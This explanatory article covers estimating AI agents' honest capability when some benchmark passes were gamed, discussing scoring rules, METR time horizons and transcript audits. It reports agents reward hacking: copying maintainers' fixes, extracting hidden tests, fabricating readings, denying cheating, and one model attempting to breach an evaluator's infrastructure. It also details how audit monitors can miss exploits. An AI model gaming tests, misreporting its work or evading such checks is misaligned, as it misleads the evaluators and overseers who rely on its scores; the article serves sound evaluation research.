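# Estimating what an AI agent can do when some of its passes were gamed

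## How agent capability is measured and how gaming enters the score

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so it can carry out work over many steps. Developers and outside evaluators measure agents by giving them tasks and counting how many they pass. Agents pass some tasks by looking up the answer or tampering with the scoring, and counting these passes can overstate how often they are able to do the work. Correcting the count means estimating what the agent would have done if those methods had been blocked.

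*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's audit from the coding-tool company Cursor, gives an example of gaming. The task was a real bug in Apache Druid, an open-source database, which the project's maintainers had already fixed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was supposed to work out a repair from the bug report and the unrepaired code. Instead it queried GitHub, the site that hosts the project, for the maintainers' change, found which files the change touched, and reproduced it. Tests that accept the maintainers' fix will also accept an accurate copy, so the result looks the same as if the agent had worked out the repair itself.

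### Tasks, attempts and graders

A task suite is a collection of tasks, each with instructions, a computing environment to work in, and a grader, which is the program, tests or model that decides whether an attempt passes or fails. An attempt is one run of an agent on one task. In SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks made from repaired bugs in public code, the agent gets the text of the bug report and the code from before the fix. It never sees the tests, and, as OpenAI explains, it passes only if all of them succeed with its change applied.

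The nonprofit evaluator METR runs a suite with a wider range of difficulty. The version that METR (2026) released in January has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take humans from seconds to more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent makes six independent attempts at each task, then METR checks them for gaming and may re-score them before any analysis. The pass rate is the number of passes divided by the number of attempts.

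Six attempts at one task give much less information about an agent's ability than one attempt at each of six tasks, because repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same result. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed every attempt on about a third, failed every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data were unanimous, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. An exploit that works once on a task is usually still there on the next attempt, so a single faulty task can add many gamed passes to the score.

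### Honest capability

Honest capability is the share of attempts the agent would pass if no exploit were available. We can't measure it directly from a record made while exploits were available, because the record doesn't show what the agent would have done without them. For example, the agent that copied the Druid fix may have been able to write one itself.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, express the inflation as a difference:

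G = S_exploit − S_intended

Here S_exploit is the score obtained through the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. Cursor estimated this gap for a whole benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, by removing the code's history, blocking most internet access and running the tasks again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, so G was 14.1 percentage points. The auditor had judged that 63% of the successful attempts retrieved the answer. The score would have fallen much further if Opus had failed all of those tasks without retrieval, so it could evidently write many of the fixes it had looked up.

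The tendency to game, meaning how often an agent takes an exploit when one is within reach, is different from capability. Differences in this tendency can reorder a ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, scored 79.2% in the ordinary set-up, against 76.3% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. In the sealed set-up, Composer scored 71.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 76.1%. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that loopholes penalise models that keep more closely to the intent of their instructions. The tendency also shifts with the prompt. Jain saw more attempts at gaming when the instructions told the agent to keep working without stopping, though such an instruction hardly changes the agent's ability to fix bugs.

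Finding exploits takes skill too. One task in Cursor's audit concerned a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line program for handling data. When the agent could not reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the machine, it inferred that somebody had already fixed it and went looking for the fix. METR (2026) observed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol packaging exploits inside intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. An evaluator interested in hacking ability might want to measure this skill. But a bug-fixing score is supposed to predict how well an agent fixes bugs, and a company's unsolved bug has no published fix to retrieve.

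### Which undeserved passes count as gaming

An attempt is gamed if the agent tried to raise its score in a way the task's designers did not intend, such as by reading the answer or altering the scoring. A gamed attempt that the grader passes is a gamed pass. In an honest pass, the agent did the task as intended.

Whether a solution counts as cheating depends on the evaluator's intent. NIST takes the same position for measurement, so a solution can count as cheating even if it broke no explicit rule and the model didn't understand that it was unwelcome. The evaluator must decide on that intent beforehand. Jain points out that some evaluations deliberately leave the web and the code's history open to see how well an agent uses a real project's surroundings. In such a test, the Druid lookup might be acceptable.

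An agent can also get an undeserved pass without gaming, because the test harness (the software that sets up and runs each attempt) can leak the answer. The SWE-bench environments that Cursor first used still contained the project's later history, including the change that fixed the bug. Such a fault in the harness leads to gaming only when an agent exploits it, as Composer 2.5 did when it found the fix in the history and applied it directly. Shao and colleagues separate the leak from its use by recording in their audit whether the agent ignored the exposed answer, came across it passively or actively used it. An agent that opens a file for good reason and finds the solution inside has not tried to cheat, but a pass that relies on that solution is not honest either. Such attempts need a separate flag because they can inflate the score as much as gaming does.

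Memorised answers are harder to detect. A model that saw the published fix during training can reproduce it without doing anything suspicious in the transcript, and blocking internet access doesn't prevent this. OpenAI cites contamination among its reasons for abandoning an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Memorisation does not count as gaming here, although it can distort a score just as much, and the two are not always easy to tell apart. Shao and colleagues describe a task that asked for a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The agent submitted a published network of 60 comparisons and received full marks, but its transcript showed no independent search for a solution. They classify this as active use of an exposed answer, but it would be memorisation under the definition above if the agent recalled the network rather than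 fetching it.

Some graders accept wrong work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Some have tests that check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers picked this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Others have tests so strict that they reject correct work, which lowers the score. An agent that passes with an incomplete fix has gamed the grader if it found out what the tests check and wrote only enough to satisfy them, but not if the fix was its real attempt at the problem.

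### Two models of passing a task

A raw pass rate treats all tasks alike, whether they take a minute or a day. Item response theory (IRT), the family of models behind many large examinations, instead relates the chance of a pass to the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the item. Its two-parameter form is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

P is the chance that the test-taker passes the item. θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, and b is the item's difficulty on the same scale. The parameter a, called discrimination, sets how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and P is one half when ability equals difficulty. For a test-taker with θ = 1 and items with a = 1.5, P is σ(1.5), or about 82%, on an easy item with b = 0, and σ(−1.5), or about 18%, on a hard item with b = 2.

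Analysts usually estimate agents' abilities and tasks' difficulties together, from a table of which agents passed which tasks, and gaming can distort both. A gamed pass on a hard task raises the agent's estimated ability. If several agents exploit the same task, its estimated difficulty also falls, so an agent that fails it without gaming looks weaker than it is.

METR's time-horizon model uses a difficulty that people can measure outside the test, namely how long the task takes a skilled human:

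P = σ(β(log h − log t))

In this formula, t is how long the task takes humans, generally calculated by METR as the geometric mean of successful human completion times. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the length of task it is estimated to pass half the time, and β (beta) sets how quickly its chance of passing falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures difficulty in human working time, and an agent may finish much faster.

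The second formula becomes the first if we write θ for log h, b for log t and a for β, which is why Nguyen and Fithian treat the time horizon as an application of IRT. However, the slope varies by agent in METR's version, rather than by item as in the standard one. METR also fits each agent separately and holds the human times fixed, so one agent's gaming cannot change another's horizon.

For example, if h = 12 hours, roughly METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and the slope is a fairly shallow β = 0.6, the predicted chance of success on a three-hour task is σ(0.6 × ln(12/3)) = σ(0.83), or about 70%. On a 48-hour task, it is 30%.

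### Why a few long tasks can move the horizon

The horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. For a strong agent, that length is close to that of the longest tasks in the suite, where there is little data to constrain the curve. Of METR's 228 tasks, only five were estimated at 16 hours or more, as The Decoder reports, and none exceeded 30 hours. The human times are also less reliable for long tasks, since METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and relied on estimates for the rest.

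Gaming even one long task can greatly increase an agent's estimated time horizon, as a simplified suite shows. Suppose an agent passes 85% of its attempts at one-hour tasks, and the only other tasks are five 16-hour tasks. It attempts each long task six times and passes 12 of the 30 attempts, or 40%. The curve through those two points crosses 50% at about 9.5 hours, which is the agent's horizon. If the agent then finds an exploit in a long task it had always failed, six fails become passes. Its pass rate on long tasks rises to 60%, and its horizon to about 37 hours. Exploiting a second such task would raise the pass rate to 80% and the horizon to roughly a million hours, because the curve would be almost flat and would cross 50% far beyond the longest task in the suite. METR's real suite has many tasks of intermediate length that constrain the curve, but gamed passes affect the horizon in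 the same way.

A few tasks can change a time horizon estimate substantially even when the passes on them appear legitimate. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon without the roughly 15% of tasks whose statements and solutions are public, and it dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A handful of machine-learning research tasks accounted for nearly all of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's analyst suspected that the drop simply reflected the estimate's sensitivity to a few tasks.

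Passes on short tasks can instead shorten the estimated horizon. When METR replaced every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The occasional failures on easy tasks had kept the fitted curve shallow, and without them it could fall more steeply. The effect of gaming on the estimated horizon therefore depends on which tasks were gamed.

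METR published its new capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. The update includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Having more long tasks should reduce each one's influence on the capability estimate, provided that they are not easy to exploit.

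The published error bars for the 228-task suite reflect part of this fragility. METR produces them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly redrawing task families, tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve to each draw. For Claude Opus 4.5, on the smaller suite that preceded the 228 tasks, METR (2026) gave a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Such an interval accounts for chance in which tasks are in the suite, but not for gaming that the audit missed or scored wrongly, because a gamed attempt recorded as a pass remains a pass in every redraw. That omission can outweigh all the uncertainty the interval covers. Changing how detected gaming was scored moved METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol from about 11 hours to more than 270.

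## Scoring gamed attempts as failures, passes or missing data

An evaluator who finds a gamed attempt can count it as a failure, count it as a pass, or drop it from the data. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, scored the gamed attempts all three ways, and published the results on 26 June.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's standard method is to mark gamed attempts as failures. This gave Sol a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted the same attempts as successes, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

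METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of what Sol can do. The 11.3-hour and 71-hour figures depend on how much of the gaming METR detected, and it had detected a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The 270-hour figure is also far beyond what the task suite can measure, since METR warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable. Discarding the gamed attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for estimating a strong agent's horizon. The 11.3-hour figure is within the suite's range and doesn't leave tasks without data, but it is correct only if Sol would have failed every task it gamed.

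The choice of scoring rule changed the estimate by a factor of at least 24, far more than other choices in the analysis do. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives to its fitted curve lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Task selection, which METR considers the most important source of uncertainty, often shifts the horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

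In the simplified suite from the previous section, the three estimates are far apart when the agent games two long tasks that it would otherwise always fail. Scoring the gamed attempts as passes raises its horizon from 9.5 hours to roughly a million hours. Scoring them as failures keeps it at 9.5 hours, which is correct in this case. Discarding them leaves 12 passes in 18 attempts at the long tasks and gives a horizon of about 100 hours.

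To assess Sol, METR fell back on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Based on these, it believed that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and concluded that it would not enable fully automated AI research and development. That conclusion does not require a precise time horizon, but it relies partly on scores supplied by the developer. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that a horizon of 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

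### What each rule assumes

Suppose an agent makes N attempts, of which H end in honest passes, G in gamed passes and the rest in fails. If the evaluator had closed the exploit beforehand, the honest passes would presumably still be passes and the fails would still be fails. Each gamed pass would have become an honest attempt with some chance of success. The average of those chances is the counterfactual pass rate, q. The expected number of passes is therefore H + qG, which gives

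honest capability = (H + qG) / N

The record contains H, G and N but not q, so each scoring rule implies a value for q. Scoring gamed attempts as failures sets q to 0, which assumes that the agent would have failed all of them had it worked honestly. Scoring them as passes sets q to 1, which assumes that it could have done all of that work honestly. Treating them as missing data divides the honest passes by the remaining attempts, giving H/(N − G). Setting this equal to (H + qG)/N and solving for q gives q = H/(N − G), so this rule assumes that the agent would have passed the gamed attempts honestly at the same rate as the others.

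The table shows the results of the three rules for 100 attempts (40 honest passes, 30 gamed passes and 30 fails), alongside the horizons for Sol.

| Rule for gamed attempts | Value of q it implies | Estimate from the 100 attempts | METR's horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 0 | 40% | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Discard | 0.571 | 57.1% | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as passes | 1 | 70% | over 270 hours |

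The same substitution works for a time horizon. METR fits its curve to the agent's observed success rate on each task, so an evaluator can replace that rate with (H + qG)/N and refit the curve with any value of q. Discarding gamed attempts is awkward here because a task's weight in METR's formula depends on the number of similar tasks in the suite, not the number of attempts. If five of the six attempts at a task are gamed, the remaining one carries the task's full weight. If all six are gamed, the task drops out of the calculation.

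### Gaming that clusters on hard tasks

Discarding gamed attempts implicitly assumes that, without gaming, the agent would have passed them as often as it passed the rest. This assumption is easy to miss, and it is often wrong because agents have more reason to look for an exploit when a task is hard.

Suppose the 100 attempts consist of 50 at easy tasks and 50 at hard ones:

| | Honest passes | Gamed passes | Fails | Pass rate after discarding |
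|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 35 | 5 | 10 | 35/45 = 77.8% |
| Hard tasks | 5 | 25 | 20 | 5/25 = 20% |

The average of the two pass rates is 48.9%, compared with 57.1% when the evaluator discards gamed attempts without regard to difficulty. The higher figure is biased because discarding removed half of the hard attempts but only a tenth of the easy ones, which raised the share of attempts on easy tasks from 50% to 64%. Working within each band restores the original mix. It also implies a much lower q, of about 0.30 across the 30 gamed passes, because most of them were on tasks that the agent rarely passed honestly.

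*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) measures capability with a version of discarding. Its agents play text games in which a program detects whether they have triggered any of a set of known hacks. The "hack-free win rate" is the probability that an agent wins a game, given that it did not hack in that game. An agent can play several games in a row and remember the earlier ones, and it often starts hacking only after gaining some experience. To keep the later games from losing influence when more of them are discarded, the metric applies the same remedy as the difficulty bands, computing a separate win rate for each position in the sequence and then averaging the rates. The result still measures the ability to win without hacking only if the games an agent hacked were no harder for it than the others at the same position.

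Difficulty bands have the same limitation. If the agent gamed the hardest of the hard tasks, it would have passed fewer than 20% of them honestly, and the 48.9% estimate is still too high. Narrower bands reduce the problem as long as each still contains honest attempts. The narrowest band is a single task, where the evaluator would compare the agent's gamed attempts with its honest ones. But if the agent gamed every attempt at the task, there are no honest attempts to compare them with.

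METR's curve is similar to banding because it predicts success from task length. If a four-hour task drops out, the curve still estimates success at that length from slightly shorter or longer tasks. If the longest tasks in the suite drop out, the curve has to extrapolate from shorter ones. The interval for Sol was so wide when METR discarded the gamed attempts because this removed several long tasks.

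### Gaming after an honest attempt has failed

Even among tasks of equal difficulty, the decision to game may depend on how the honest work is going. Suppose an agent has an honest capability of 40% and turns to an exploit only when its own solution has failed. If the exploit works in half of the 60 failures out of 100 attempts, the record will contain 40 honest passes, 30 gamed passes and 30 fails, as in the example above. Every gamed pass has replaced a fail, so q is zero and failure scoring gives the right answer. Discarding the gamed attempts gives 57.1%. If the exploit worked every time, there would be no fails left and discarding would give 100% instead of 40%.

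*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes an extreme case from the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) tests of hacking ability. AISI had misconfigured one task, which made it impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did not succeed. If the model had passed this way, q would have been exactly zero, because no honest attempt could have passed.

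q can still be above zero after a failed first try. If the exploit had been closed, an agent that turned to it halfway through its budget would have had the other half for honest work, and its second or third solution might have passed.

Some agents try an exploit before attempting the task honestly. If an agent looks up a published fix before trying to write one, the attempt gives little evidence about whether it could have written the fix itself, and q may be close to the agent's ordinary pass rate on similar tasks. Failure scoring underestimates such an agent. Suppose two agents each pass 60% of attempts when they work honestly. One never games. The other takes a shortcut straight away in 30 of its 100 attempts, passes all 30, and passes 42 of the remaining 70 honestly. Failure scoring gives them 60% and 42%, and success scoring gives them 60% and 72%. Discarding the gamed attempts gives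 the correct 60% for both, because in this example the choice to game was unrelated to whether the agent would have succeeded honestly.

No single rule is right for every agent, and models in the same ranking may need different rules. Evaluators can measure q instead of assuming it by doing a sealed rerun, which is a fresh attempt with the exploit closed.

Scoring gamed attempts as failures has the practical advantage that gaming can never raise an agent's pass rate. If evaluators discard these attempts instead, an agent can raise its pass rate by gaming tasks it would have failed, since this removes them from the denominator. But scoring them as failures can understate ability, and how much that matters depends on what the score is for. A company choosing a coding agent may prefer a cautious estimate. An underestimate is a bigger problem for an evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities,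 because a model that gamed a task in testing may still be able to do it when it has to.

### Reporting a range

An evaluator who doesn't know q can still report a range for honest capability. If q is between 0 and 1, that range is H/N to (H + G)/N, or 40% to 70% in the example. Econometricians call this partial identification. The data and some weak assumptions narrow a quantity to a range, and only stronger assumptions can reduce it to a single number.

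Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski (1995) worked out limits of this kind in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, for data in which some share of the records may be wrong. They distinguish corrupted data, where errors can depend on the true value in any way, from contaminated data, where errors are independent of it. Suppose we know that an agent passed 70% of its attempts and gamed at most 30%, but not which ones. If the data are corrupted, honest capability could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, since the gamed attempts might all be among the passes or all among the fails. If an audit finds that exactly 30% of the attempts were gamed, all of them passes, the upper limit falls to 70%. If we also assume that the data are only contaminated, so that gaming was unrelated to whether the agent would have succeeded, the range shrinks to 57.1%, the same estimate we get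 by discarding the gamed attempts.

The width of the range is G/N, the share of all attempts that ended in a gamed pass. Running more attempts of the same kind reduces the sampling error around each limit but does not narrow the range. If 30% of an agent's attempts end in gamed passes, the range will be 30 points wide however many times the evaluator runs the suite. The range narrows if agents game less. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

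Moderate assumptions can also narrow the range. An evaluator can often reasonably assume that an agent would have done no better on the tasks it gamed than on other tasks of similar difficulty. With the two difficulty bands above, this narrows the range from 40% to 70% down to 40% to 48.9%. Before assuming this, the evaluator should check which tasks the agent gamed, because the assumption would be wrong for an agent that mostly games easy tasks to save effort.

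The limits hold only if H and G are correct. Suppose the audit catches 20 of the 30 gamed passes and records the other ten as honest. The reported range becomes 50% to 70%. If the agent gamed only after failing, its honest capability is 40%, which is outside the range. Missed gaming raises the lower limit but doesn't change the upper one, because the total number of passes stays the same. Wrongly flagging an honest pass as gamed is less harmful, because it makes the range wider than necessary but the range still contains the true value. Missed gaming is a realistic concern, since AISI treats the counts from its own automated monitor as lower-bound estimates. An evaluator who can estimate the audit's error rates can adjust the limits to account for them.

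The upper limit can also be wrong, because the formula counts an attempt as an ordinary fail even when the agent ran out of time trying an exploit that didn't work. If the exploit had been closed, the agent might have spent that time on the task and passed. If 10 of the 30 fails in the example were of this kind, honest capability could be as high as 80%. An audit should therefore record unsuccessful gaming too.

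For time horizons there is a further complication. More passes always mean a higher pass rate, but as the previous section showed, more passes on short tasks can lower the horizon. Failure scoring and success scoring may therefore not give the lowest and highest possible horizons. Suppose that in the simplified suite the pass rate on one-hour tasks is 85% with gamed passes counted as failures and 95% with them counted as successes, and that the corresponding rates on 16-hour tasks are 40% and 60%:

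| | 16-hour tasks: 40% | 16-hour tasks: 60% |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour tasks: 85% | 9.5 hours | 37 hours |
| One-hour tasks: 95% | 11 hours | 25 hours |

Applying one rule to the whole suite gives a horizon of 9.5 or 25 hours, depending on the rule. The horizon would be 37 hours if the agent could honestly do the long tasks it gamed but not the short ones. That combination is unlikely, but smaller differences in q between short and long tasks are plausible. To find safe limits for a horizon, an evaluator has to vary q separately for tasks of different lengths.

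### Skipped and rushed answers in exams

When students skip exam questions or run out of time, the missing answers are not a random sample, because students tend to skip questions they can't do. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", meaning that the chance of a value being missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for all the recorded data. Discarding gamed attempts also leaves data missing not at random when an agent games because it is about to fail.

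Examiners can count a missing answer as wrong, which is like scoring a gamed attempt as a failure, or ignore it, which is like discarding the attempt. Suppose one student answers 30 of 40 questions and gets 24 right, while another answers all 40 and gets 28 right. If blanks count as wrong, the first student scores 60% and the second 70%. If blanks are ignored, the first student scores 80% and the second still scores 70%.

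PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, has used both methods. Until 2012 it counted the questions a student had not reached by the end of the test as wrong when estimating the student's ability. From 2015 it treated them as if they had not been on that student's test, but still counted as wrong any questions the student had skipped earlier in the test.

The choice affects how countries compare, because students in different countries differ in how quickly they work and how readily they leave questions blank. In *Reframing rankings in educational assessments* (*Science*, 2021), Steffi Pohl, Esther Ulitzsch and Matthias von Davier argued that country rankings mix proficiency with test-taking behaviour, and that assessments should separate the two and report both. In models of this kind, the analyst estimates the tendency to skip as a second trait alongside ability. If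 students who skip more also tend to get more of their answered questions wrong, the model treats a blank as weaker evidence of low ability than a wrong answer. An evaluator could likewise estimate an agent's tendency to game and report it next to its honest capability.

Rushed answers are closer to gaming, since a lucky guess earns a mark that the student's knowledge did not produce. *An Application of Item Response Time* (Steven Wise and Christine DeMars, 2006) presents a model that sets a time threshold for each question and treats any faster answer as a guess. The model gives a guess a fixed chance of being right whatever the student's ability, such as one in four for a question with four options, so only the slower answers affect the ability estimate. On real and simulated test data containing rapid guesses, the model fitted better than a standard IRT model and estimated the difficulty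 of the questions more accurately, and its ability estimates agreed better with other measures of the students' proficiency.

This amounts to discarding the guesses and adjusting for the difficulty of the remaining questions, much like the difficulty bands above. It works if students guess because they are bored or tired. If they guess because they see that a question is too hard for them, the model overestimates their ability, just as discarding overestimates an agent that games only after it has failed. Answer time alone does not always distinguish these cases. An agent's transcript can be more informative because it may show how much honest work the agent did before it turned to the exploit, and whether that work was failing.

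## Finding gamed attempts in transcripts

To calculate the range from H/N to (H + G)/N, an evaluator has to know which passes the agent gamed. Evaluators usually find out through a transcript audit, a review of the actions recorded in each attempt. There are too many transcripts for people to read in full, so language models do most of the reading and people check a sample.

Scale AI, which created SWE-bench Pro, published a detailed audit procedure in September 2026. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) used it on 3,810 passing attempts from 29 cohorts, each made up of one model's attempts at one benchmark.

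### How an audit works

Before reading any transcripts, the auditor has to establish what the task allows, because the same action can be fine in one task and gaming in another. Saving results for reuse is ordinary programming, but it defeats a test meant to time the calculation. HackDetect, Shao and colleagues' audit tool, starts from the intended task, the resources the agent may use, the information it should not have and the scoring rule.

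The instructions given to agents often don't fully specify which methods are allowed. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess. Astra used a chess engine available on the machine in all 20 attempts. Hoang then added a definition limiting "your own ability" to the model's own knowledge and reasoning, and Astra used the engine in none of five attempts. An auditor could reasonably call the first 20 attempts gamed or not, depending on how they read the original instructions.

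Next, a program scans each transcript for warning signs. Scale AI's version looks for use of the code's history, contact with outside websites and access to files that the grader depends on. If the agent looked at the code's history, the program also compares what the agent saw with what it submitted. In one flagged attempt, the two shared 78% of their identifiers (the names of functions, variables and so on). The scan only guides the judge, which reads every passing attempt, flagged or not. HackDetect relies more on its scan, which chooses the excerpts that the judge examines, so the judge may never see an exploit that the scan overlooks.

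For tasks with definite answers, an auditor can trace where each answer came from. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) checks whether each correct value appeared in the output of a command, came from the task's inputs or was typed in by the agent. A correct value that the agent neither computed nor read is suspicious. But this method misses a made-up value if the agent puts it in a script and runs the script, because the value then looks computed.

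A language model, the primary judge, then reads the transcript together with the scan's flags, the grader's output and the submitted work. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that such judges are good at spotting clear cases in programming tasks. The judge has to go by what the agent did, since the agent's own account may be false. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the five models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks would not admit to cheating when asked.

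A second judge challenges the first judge's verdict. If the first judge found the pass legitimate, the second tries to show that it was a violation, without knowing the first verdict. If the first judge found a violation, the second sees the verdict and the reasoning and checks whether the evidence holds up. When the two disagree, a different model makes the final decision. Disagreements changed the verdict in 7.9% of cases. Sediqin and colleagues instead find a violation only if at least two of three judgments do.

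Finally, people check a sample by hand. Two Scale AI researchers independently labelled 39 attempts and agreed on 31, and the judges' labels matched theirs on all 31. The other eight were presumably the hardest to classify, and this comparison doesn't test the judges on them.

### Unearned passes and violations

Scale AI's judges give each pass one of three labels. A pass is "legitimate" if the solution reflects the ability that the task is meant to test, and the judges assume this unless they find evidence against it. Otherwise the pass is "unearned". It becomes an "unearned violation" if the transcript also contains direct evidence of three things:

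- **Mechanism:** the agent bypassed or manipulated the evaluation in a specific way, or deliberately misrepresented its work.
- **Intent:** the agent knowingly chose to do so, unless the act is deceptive in itself.
- **Relevance to the grade:** the act affected the grading or the submitted answer, or was meant to.

In one violation, the agent was supposed to write a test file but found the project's own version online, asked for the text verbatim and submitted a close copy. Retrieving the file was the mechanism, asking for the verbatim text showed intent, and the copied details appeared in the graded work. In another attempt, the agent wrote all seven requested tests but put them in a new file, although the scoring guide required an existing one. It passed anyway, and the judges labelled the pass unearned but not a violation, because nothing suggested that the agent was trying to fool the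 grader.

Violations correspond roughly to gamed passes, or G in the formula. Some are plain fabrication. For example, one agent invented temperature readings after a data request failed and used one in its answer.

The passes labelled only "unearned" are harder to place. Many belong under the separate flag for passes that were neither honest nor gamed. But Scale AI also uses "unearned" for attempts in which the agent tried to game the task and the exploit was blocked or made no difference. If the agent then passed the task honestly, the pass belongs in H. An evaluator who removes every unearned pass from H will therefore remove some honest ones.

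### From an exposed answer to a misleading score

An agent may have had access to an answer without needing it to pass. HackDetect therefore checks whether three things are true: the task exposed something that could raise the score, the agent used it, and the score is misleading because it credits the agent with an ability that the attempt didn't demonstrate. To call a score misleading, HackDetect requires evidence from the transcript, the submitted work and the grader's output.

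If an agent opens a file containing hidden answers but does not use them in its submission, the evaluator need not exclude the attempt. The same goes for an agent that copies exposed answers but gets no credit for them, although the auditor should still record the copying. A score can also mislead when the agent did nothing strategic. Shao and colleagues, for example, found a grader that gave full marks to an invalid submission.

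Showing that an agent did not use an answer is harder than showing that it did. Copied text is easy to see, but an agent might use the answer only to learn which file to change, then write the change itself. Similarity between the submission and the answer is not conclusive either, because programmers who fix the same bug independently will use many of the same names from the surrounding code. To judge how much similarity to expect, an auditor could compare the submission with solutions by agents that had no access to the answer.

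### Violation rates on SWE-bench Pro

Luo and colleagues compared models from the same developer on SWE-bench Pro tasks the models had passed. They counted a task as a violation if any passing attempt at it was a violation. The last column of the table adds the passes that were unearned but not violations.

| Model | Tasks compared | Violation rate (95% interval) | All unearned passes |
|---|---|---|---|
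| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% (15 to 38) | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% (60 to 84) | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% (4 to 25) | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2% (1 to 7) | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% (59 to 76) | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% (0 to 4) | 4% |

The rate rose steeply up to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and then fell just as steeply. Luo and colleagues call these comparisons descriptive, meaning they describe what happened in these runs and do not measure a fixed property of each model. The runs came from existing records, and the agents did not all have the same access to the internet or the code's history. The newest models also passed fewer of the exploitable tasks.

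Differences in access to hidden answers could explain much of the fall. Most of it was in one category, the use of reference solutions and other hidden answers, often found in the code's history. Across the audit's five benchmarks, OpenAI's count in this category fell from 84 for Sol to one for Astra, and Anthropic's fell from 33 for Fable 5 to seven for Fable 5.1. Removing the history from the test environment would have a similar effect, so Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment.

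The two developers' models also can't be compared directly, because they ran in different agent software. OpenAI's sample of tasks may not be typical of the benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex and Sol both passed all 104 tasks in the sample, whereas Opus 4.8, a strong model, scored 87.1% on the full benchmark in Cursor's test with the exploits open.

These rates are shares of passes, so an evaluator also needs the number of attempts to estimate honest capability. Fable 5 attempted 70 tasks once each (N = 70) and passed 52, of which 39 were violations (G = 39) and 13 were legitimate (H = 13). Its honest capability on this sample was therefore between 19% and 74%, a range too wide to be of much use without some evidence about q.

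### How gaming depends on the task

The same model can game some suites much more often than others. METR's 2025 audit of OpenAI's o3, which Luo and colleagues cite, found gaming in 30.4% of attempts on RE-Bench and 0.7% on HCAST. RE-Bench is a small set of machine-learning research problems, each sized for about eight hours of expert work. HCAST is a larger set of mostly shorter tasks, many of them in software. Agents could see the scoring function in RE-Bench, which may be one reason for the difference.

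Scale AI's audit shows a similar spread. Fable 5's violation rate was 73% on SWE-bench Pro, but 10% on SWE Atlas, where agents write tests, and 1.5% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. On MCP Atlas, which tests the use of outside tools and data services, it had no violations in 295 tasks.

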